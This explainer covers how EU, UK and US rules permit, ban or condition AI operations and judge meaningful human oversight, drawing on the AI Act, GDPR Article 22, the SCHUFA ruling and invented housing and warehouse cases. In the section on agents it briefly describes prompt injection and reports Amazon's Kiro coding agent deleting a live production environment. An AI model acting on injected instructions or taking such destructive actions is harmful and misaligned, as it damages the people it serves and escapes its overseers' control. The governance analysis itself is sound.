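# Permitted and Prohibited AI Operations: How Rules Draw the Line and How Human Control Is Assessed

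## What do rules look at when they permit or forbid an AI operation?

An AI operation is a single action by an AI system that has an effect, such as ranking a job applicant, sending a payment or changing a line of code. Laws and official guidelines in many countries allow some operations outright, forbid a few, and allow many others on conditions. These distinctions matter more as AI agents spread. Agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal by using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. An agent may already have acted on a bad decision, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot can still choose not to follow it.

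Very few rules apply to "AI" as such. Legislators regulate something narrower, and their choice determines much of what a rule can cover.

### Capability, purpose, action, decision

Some rules depend on what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains one for general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build many different products. A model with "high impact capabilities" falls into a class with extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Computation is only a proxy for ability, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed expert session in London in December 2025, records the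 worry that better methods will produce the same abilities with less computation. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold as methods improve.

Other rules look at a system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential public services. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the uses the annex names within these areas. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to strict duties. The annex therefore covers a model that ranks benefit claims, even if that model is far less capable than a holiday-planning model that the annex doesn't cover.

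A rule can also apply to a single action, no matter who asked for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a proposal by a group of AI researchers and policy specialists, separates uses that people must not make of AI from actions that a system must not take even on a legitimate request, such as spying through webcams to help its user. The group expects penalties after the event when people misuse AI, and would add design requirements before release to prevent the prohibited system actions. The proposal has no legal force, and the group admits that some of its proposed red lines are hard to define. For instance, what counts as useful advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the person asking already knows.

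Many older laws apply to decisions about people, however those decisions are made. American lenders, for example, must give rejected borrowers specific reasons, whether the refusal came from an algorithm, a spreadsheet or a loan officer. The National Law Review, surveying US rules in late 2025, notes that the consumer finance regulator does not accept "the algorithm" as a reason.

Whether an AI model may be used depends on what it is used for, which step uses it and whom it concerns. If a model's training passed the 10²⁵ mark, its developer may sell it but has extra duties. A laboratory may use the same model to summarise papers. A city that uses it to judge benefit claims is running a high-risk system. A police force breaks the law if it uses the model to predict, from a personality profile alone, who will commit a crime. However, the force may use it to support an officer's assessment of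 a suspect if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a law firm's commentary.

### Four tests

Whatever a rule attaches to, the answers to four questions often determine whether an operation is permitted or forbidden. The questions are meant to help readers compare texts, and regulators weight them very differently.

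- **Who decided?** An operation is human-decided if a person chose or approved its content, knew what it was and was free to refuse.
- **How bounded is it?** Somebody must have limited its purpose, scope, amount, duration or place in advance, and something must enforce the limit. Telling an agent to "be careful with money" bounds nothing. A bank card with a €200 limit does.
- **How reversible is it?** What counts is whether someone can undo the effects at acceptable cost within the time in which an error would come to light (a later section gives the formal account).
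- **How well documented is it?** The record should let an outsider reconstruct what the system did, on what data, and who approved it.

No single safeguard is enough, whether it is human approval, reversibility, a spending limit or record-keeping. An official can sign an order to demolish the wrong house, and the demolition cannot be undone. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity has still discriminated, even after reversing the decision the next morning. A €200 card limit prevents one large theft but allows a thousand small ones unless it also covers the total. A complete record of an unlawful operation is mainly useful as evidence for prosecuting it.

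### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The question of who decided has the most terminology. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the step. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the system runs without direct human intervention.

People can have control over an AI system even when they are out of the loop. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), points out that somebody still decides beforehand whether to run the system, and can build in an automatic off switch. Stock markets do this when their computers suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. He adds that the less anybody can intervene during operation, the more evidence of safety the operator needs before starting. He is equally wary of putting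 a person in the loop, because someone who knows only what the system displays may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". "In the loop" therefore describes how the process is set up, and whether the approver has any real control is a separate question with its own criteria.

Engineers have had a finer scale for decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer can share control of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and their ten levels of automation became the standard reference. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9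 only if its programming calls for a report. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Human-in-the-loop control ends at level 5. From level 6, silence counts as consent, even when the reviewer is away. Levels 6 and 7 correspond roughly to a human on the loop. From level 8, the person may learn of a mistake too late to do anything about it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have a different level of automation. For example, a system may leave the final choice entirely to a person but automate the analysis that determines which cases that person sees.

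Designers of AI agents now adapt these scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at different levels, because they regard autonomy as a developer's choice rather than a by-product of capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act, including the tools within reach. An agent that runs all day unwatched but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps consulting its user has the reverse. Who decides and how bounded the operation is can therefore vary independently, so a rule that sets one does not determine the other.

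These scales can be misread in two ways. In the framework by Feng and colleagues, the "user" may be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person. The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints the five roles beside an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). The user is the consultant at level 3 of the newer scale, but the AI is the consultant at level 2 of the older one, so a company policy that capped agents at "consultant level" could mean either. Levels can be translated between scales, but someone has to do it explicitly, as *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) does by relating its own five levels to ranges on the 1978 scale.

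No level on any scale makes an operation lawful. That depends on the form of the rule.

### Three forms of legal line

**An outright ban** applies whatever safeguards surround the practice, including human approval. Article 5 of the AI Act lists the EU's bans, including those on social scoring and subliminal manipulation. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* counts ten banned practices, two of them added by an amending law with effect from 2 December 2026, and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Human judgement can still affect whether a practice meets the definition of a banned one. For example, the ban on crime prediction does not cover a tool that supports an assessment a person is already making on hard facts.

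Police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places is **banned unless a person approves it**. Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may start before registering, provided they register without undue delay. Because the approver is outside the organisation that wants to act, this is a much stronger check than a dialog box that the system's own user can dismiss.

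**Permission with duties** applies to high-risk systems under Annex III and is common in the United States. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools if they commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. Texas lets doctors use AI in medical decisions if they keep human oversight and tell the patient. The National Law Review describes both laws. Operators do not need approval before starting. Documentation matters most in this form, because an operator who cannot show the audit or the notice has no defence.

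### Law, guidance and bills

Rules with similar wording can differ completely in legal force. A law in force binds people and courts apply it, but readers still need to check when its provisions apply and whether they are being enforced. The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under them. The Act also sets duties for Annex III systems, but these do not yet apply. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, advises organisations to use the extended timeline to prepare.

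Guidance sets out how an authority interprets the law, and the authority can withdraw it. In September 2025 the US housing department withdrew its guidance on disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. The National Law Review stresses that the Fair Housing Act and the Supreme Court ruling behind that guidance still stand, so a landlord who treated the withdrawal as permission would be taking a legal risk. Draft guidance carries even less weight, such as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which was released for consultation.

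A bill binds nobody. Virginia's legislature passed one on high-risk AI, and the governor vetoed it in March 2025.

### A housing office

An invented case puts these pieces to work. A city housing office in the EU gives an agent five jobs, set up as follows.

| Operation | Who decided? | Bounded? | Reversible? | Documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications nightly | The agent alone | Yes: current list, fixed criteria | Yes, until someone lets a flat from the list | Yes: all scores |
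| Drafts letters | An officer edits and sends | Yes: fixed templates | Yes, until dispatch | Partly: final version only |
| Books viewings | The agent alone | Yes: office hours, two per applicant | Yes: anyone can cancel | Yes: calendar log |
| Rejects applicants | An officer approves 300 in a four-hour morning | Partly: any applicant on the list | Partly: appeal, but the flat may go | Partly: officer and time, no reason |
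| Deletes old files | The agent alone | Yes: files over six years old | No, once the backup expires | Partly: file numbers only |

The viewings fail a test based on who made the decision, but hardly anyone should object to that. The rejections pass on paper because an officer approves each one. But approving 300 in four hours leaves her 48 seconds per applicant, and it is doubtful that she knows what she is approving in more than a formal sense. If she is wrong, an appeal may restore the applicant's place in the queue but not the flat.

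The law treats sorting much more strictly than the viewings, although these look like the two safest jobs in the table. Point 5(a) of Annex III, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or revoke it, and the Act's recitals include housing assistance. The European Commission says that a system that only recommends which official should assess an application falls outside the point. Ranking the applicants themselves is probably covered, because the order of the list influences who gets a home. Ranking applicants and choosing among them are separate functions, a distinction Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. Here a person makes every final choice but never considers the applicant in place 900.

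Data protection law may require the office to delete files, even though deletion is irreversible and nobody approved it, which would seem to justify a ban. American hiring rules also include duties both to keep and to delete. California makes employers keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and Illinois makes them destroy an applicant's interview video within 30 days of a request. The office also has to check what it deletes, since an old file may be the only evidence of why it turned someone down. A simple fix is to move files into a locked folder for a few months before erasing them, if the retention rules allow the delay. That makes the step reversible for a while without adding a human reviewer. The same fix does little for the rejections, because by the time anyone looks, another family may be living in the flat.

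## What does human involvement change under the EU AI Act?

In the housing office described above, an officer approves every rejection, but this doesn't change the legal category of the agent that ranks the applicants. Under the EU AI Act, an earlier human assessment can keep a police tool out of the Article 5 bans, and how people and software divide the work can sometimes take a system out of the high-risk class. Otherwise, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it doesn't change their status.

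The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added two bans and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The Act's core requirements stayed the same, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders.

### Bans that turn on a human decision

The crime-prediction ban described earlier, Article 5(1)(d), covers predictions based solely on personality traits or profiling. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability, behaviour or movements. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts.

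The word "already" matters most in the exception, because it requires evidence that exists independently of the software's output. If detectives have footage of a man leaving a burgled shop, they may use software to help them judge whether he took part. They may not start from a list of likely burglars that the software generated from personality profiles, even if a detective reads and signs it, because the signature adds no evidence. The ban also doesn't cover predictions unrelated to anyone's character. Recital 42 of the Act mentions customs officers who use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are.

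Live biometric identification compares people's faces, or other bodily features such as their gait, with a database while cameras are filming them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the only three purposes for which police may use it in public places: searching for missing people and the victims of certain serious crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected or convicted of serious crimes that appear on a fixed list. National law must also permit the use, so police in a member state without such a law may not use it in public places at all.

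Even then, police need authorisation from a judge or other outside authority for each use. The judge or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and the use must stay within strict limits of time, place and persons. In an urgent case, police may start using the system first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

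Even when a judge has authorised live identification, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it rests solely on the system's output. An officer who detained someone because of a match alone would probably break this rule. Live identification is unusual in that the Act applies all four tests from the previous section to it: an outsider decides, the use has limits, police must delete the results of an unauthorised search (though this doesn't undo an arrest), and they must notify the supervisory authorities of each use.

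One of the two bans that the Omnibus added covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Only the person depicted can give this consent, so approval by the user or a moderator is irrelevant. The other new ban, on child sexual abuse material, has no exception for consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts the two bans as one, so it lists nine prohibited practices instead of the ten mentioned earlier.

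The European Commission notes that most systems that fall under an exception in Article 5 are high-risk. A system that avoids a ban is therefore usually still subject to heavy duties.

### Why adding a reviewer does not remove high-risk status

The high-risk class covers Annex III systems and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission treats intended purpose as the only basis for classifying Annex III systems, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must also classify it before the first sale, when nobody has yet appointed a reviewer. A company that sells software for ranking CVs therefore can't change the software's classification by writing in the manual that a recruiter must approve every rejection.

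The Commission's one qualification is that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that the software performs only a minor task, as the exemption in Article 6(3) requires.

All this comes from a draft that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation was open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's web page summarising the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by October 2026, and reports conflict about when it will. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission has promised adoption by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm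 SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable, but it may simply be older, since it still gives the consultation's original closing date of 23 June.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions, on the premise that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The examples in this table follow the Commission's draft.

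| Condition | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flags contradictions in a finished piece of work | Checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones for quality control | Infers criteria from earlier decisions and proposes a new assessment |
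| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance | Recommends an outcome in an individual case |

*Narrow procedural tasks* are mostly clerical. Software may scan visa files, convert them to text, put them into fixed folders, mark exact duplicates, and identify incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. It loses the exemption once it scores, ranks or hides material. In the housing office, sorting applications by the number of bedrooms requested would probably qualify for the exemption, but sorting them by need would not.

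*Improving completed human work* requires a person to have finished the activity and reached a result. The software may then make the result clearer or check it for errors, but it may not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. A tool can qualify if it tidies the wording of a rejection letter, but not if it changes the rejection to an acceptance. Even a correct acceptance would replace the human decision.

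The *detecting deviations* condition gives software more influence than the other conditions do. The Act's example is a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. Its findings may lead someone to change a grade, so the exemption depends on "proper human review", which the European Commission interprets as a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the same material as the original assessment. The software must also give information about each discrepancy, because a flag alone gives the reviewer little to examine. A system would not qualify for the exemption if its provider intended the school to correct every flagged grade automatically.

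*Preparatory tasks* take place before an assessment begins. Indexing, searching and linking documents can all count, provided that the results are general background for the person who decides. The Commission draws a strict line at recommendations: a system that evaluates a specific case plays a decisive role, even if the official is free to ignore it. One could object that officials might overrule a poor recommendation, while a search tool that misses a crucial file can mislead them without anybody noticing. The strict line does have a practical advantage. The provider has to classify the system before release, and can't yet know how far each official will lean on it. (A later section looks at experiments on how often people do.)

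A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The Commission's example is a recruitment tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The deviation check might qualify by itself, but the tool stays high-risk because it profiles people, even though they are the recruiters and not the applicants. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to assess whether goods comply with the rules doesn't profile anyone. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, unless the purpose is to predict or judge something about them. Annex III consists largely of systems that evaluate people, so many claims to the exemption probably fail because of profiling.

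A provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, without advance approval from any authority. It documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the requirement to enter a short summary of those reasons in the database, so outsiders can still see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the full assessment, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

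### What the overseer must be able to do

For a system that remains high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
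- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list doesn't include approving each output before it takes effect, so an arrangement with a human on the loop is compatible with Article 14. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This may mean an approval step for some systems, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the provider. Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do, so a system can satisfy it even if the overseer has never overridden a result. Whether a person or a machine really made a particular decision is a question for Article 22 of the GDPR, which the next section covers.

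Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to one-to-one verification, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport chip. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, the European Commission considers that comparison remote biometric identification.

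The Act allows EU or national law to waive its most demanding human check, the two-person rule, as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large gap, because mistakes may do the most harm in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Any input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and they must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system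 at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use.

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must also get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it when they are first trying to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

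The housing officer may be competent, trained and entitled to refuse, but she has 48 seconds per applicant, and Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that this falls short of the "necessary support" the article requires, but a deployer could reply that support means staff and equipment. Neither the Act nor the draft guidelines set a minimum time.

### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Standards matter because a provider that follows an officially published one is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in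 April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

Many systems will not have to comply even then. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the unchanged model. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool put on the market in November 2027 without ever coming under Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the housing office would have to meet that deadline even if its agent never changed. The Article 5 bans apply to old and new systems alike.

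### Whether the Act fits agents

Capable AI agents arrived after legislators had drafted the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that it applies to agents in principle but argue that it works badly for them in practice. They object that Article 14's "stop" button is useful if halting a system leaves things safe, but an agent that places orders or makes payments may have finished the harmful step before anyone presses the button, and there may be no safe state to return to. They also argue that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, while control of fast agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

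Gardhouse and Oueslati make similar points about other requirements. The Act's accuracy rules are written for outputs that are either right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The data rules are written for a fixed dataset that a provider can check before release, while an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The list of attacks that system providers must guard against omits prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

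In its draft guidelines, the European Commission appears to hold that the existing categories already cover agents. It treats components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. Suppose one agent extracts housing applicants' incomes, another summarises their circumstances and a third orders the list. The first might look like a narrow procedural tool, but the combination ranks people for housing and is therefore high-risk. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agent that books viewings could be exempt if the housing office ran it as a separate service.

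Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission goes further and denies the exemption to any component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Taken literally, this would make a duplicate detector high-risk in an Annex III setting just because an agent calls it. The sentence cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, but the Commission probably meant paragraph 75, which requires the linked components to serve a high-risk purpose. The final version should correct this, because providers of agents could reach opposite conclusions from the two passages.

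Under the draft, the European Commission also counts high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose agent's intended purpose if the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude screening job applicants if the company's advertisements show the agent doing it. A customer who gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task that its provider had excluded can also take on the provider's duties. The Omnibus mentions agents only in a technology list that organisations must use when they apply to assess high-risk systems.

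These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Commission explains which agents are high-risk, while Gardhouse and Oueslati ask how providers of those agents can meet the requirements. The Commission has left that question to separate guidelines it has not yet issued. Gardhouse and Oueslati somewhat understate what the Act already contains. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, which could include an approval gate before an irreversible step. But they are right that a stop button can't reverse a payment that has already gone through, and the Act doesn't specify which steps need a gate.

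A bigger limitation is that most agents probably fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud service. Writing and deploying code is not in itself an Annex III use. Unless the agent was a safety component of critical infrastructure, Article 14 would not have applied to it even if the high-risk rules had been in force. The Act's human oversight requirement depends on a system's purpose, but an agent with an ordinary purpose can still take irreversible actions.

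## When has a person, not the machine, decided about someone?

The EU's main rule on whether a person or a machine made a particular decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 14 of the AI Act instead covers what an overseer can do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

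An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators decided early on that a click by an employee is not enough to make a decision human. If it were, any company could escape Article 22 by hiring someone to click. In April 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summed up the British and European guidance, which requires human review to be more than a token gesture. Reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret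 it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

A similar standard applies when someone asks for human intervention after an automated decision. The ICO quotes the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national regulators, as requiring a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

A person can therefore review a case before or after the decision. Properly reviewing it beforehand takes the decision outside Article 22, while reviewing it afterwards provides a remedy for a decision the machine has already made. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK from London's local-government technology office, similarly distinguishes review that determines whether a decision was solely automated from review as a compliance task. It calls for both to be timely, meaningful and competent.

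### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with credit scores. It estimates how likely someone is to do things such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong.

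SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

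In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that scoring by SCHUFA, the credit agency, was automated profiling. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

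The CJEU also pointed out that treating the score as merely a preparatory step would leave a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but OQ would be unable to get it from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because by its own account it had made no decision, and the bank generally doesn't have it.

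The Court held that Article 22 prohibits scoring of this kind unless an exception applies. It did not rule that SCHUFA had broken the law, and left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute on credit scores provided an exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, since the statute regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, observes that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact, the banks' near-automatic refusals. The same score might therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it but not when it goes to one that investigates for itself, so a credit agency's legal position depends on customers whose procedures it doesn't control. The judgment also gives no threshold. "Almost all cases" is enough, but the Court didn't have to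 say whether 70% would be.

The ruling matters for human review because it means a score can be a decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal, as long as the bank almost always follows the score. However, the case involved three parties, and the Court stressed the gap in legal protection that can arise when one company produces a score and another acts on it. If an employer both produces a ranking and acts on it, SCHUFA isn't needed to establish who is responsible, and it may be enough to ask the older question of whether the human review was a token gesture.

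### Later rulings and the proposed reform

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests. The ruling does not change the test for whether a person made the decision, but it makes it much harder for a company to refuse a request like OQ's by citing trade secrecy.

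The European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The new text would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. This is partly a change of presentation, because the CJEU had already held in SCHUFA that the right is a prohibition with exceptions and applies whether or not anybody invokes it. The contract exception would change more. A company could rely on it even if a person could have made the same decision, which would no longer count as a reason that automation isn't "necessary". The rules would still cover only "solely" automated decisions, so it would remain a problem that a company can add a reviewer who has only a nominal role.

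### The newer tests in the UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). British organisations may now leave most significant decisions to a machine if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The restrictions remain tight for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

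A decision is solely automated under the Act if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to require more of reviewers, or to approve a weak form of review for a whole industry.

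The California privacy agency's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they meet all the conditions in the right-hand column below. The agency finalised the rules in July 2025, and businesses that use such technology must comply from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025).

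| | UK: Article 22A and the regulator's reading | California: privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to alter the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Work | Exercises real influence before the decision takes effect | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| Power | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis |
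| Profiling | The more it determined the result, the weaker the claim of human involvement | Not part of the test |
| If the review falls short | Safeguards apply, with strict limits on sensitive data | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

The UK entries on knowledge, work and power come from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which contrasts a reviewer who has real influence with a "rubber stamp". The ICO's detailed guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is less settled because the regulator published it as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026. It is meant to feed into a statutory code of practice.

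California's wording requires more of the reviewer. A person who studies a score carefully but looks at nothing else has not met the condition if other relevant information exists. The British wording has the advantage of mentioning discretion, which gives a regulator grounds to object when a reviewer has formal authority to reject recommendations but is under orders to accept nine out of ten.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the draft, warns organisations to identify the right decision before they assess whether a human was involved in it. Its example is a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients into urgency categories, which determine who is seen first. The sorting is the decision, and a doctor who later examines each patient carefully does so after the software has determined how long they waited.

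The same British statute, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An opportunity that nobody has ever used would seem to be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament evidently knew how to write a rule that requires only the presence of a person, so it is difficult to read "meaningful human involvement" in the general rule as requiring no more than that.

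### Sixty dismissals in an hour

Suppose a logistics company wants to dismiss 60 warehouse workers. Software ranks the whole workforce by speed, errors and days absent, and sends the bottom 60 names to a manager, who confirms them all within an hour. Her screen shows each worker's name, rank and score, with a link to the personnel file. The log shows that she opened four of the files.

California's rules require the reviewer to meet every condition. She probably knows how to read the score, and the company may well have authorised her to strike names off the list. But for 56 of the workers she looked only at the output, although relevant information was one click away, so she fails the condition about analysis. The company therefore used automated decision-making technology on those 56 people and owes them the notices and rights that go with it.

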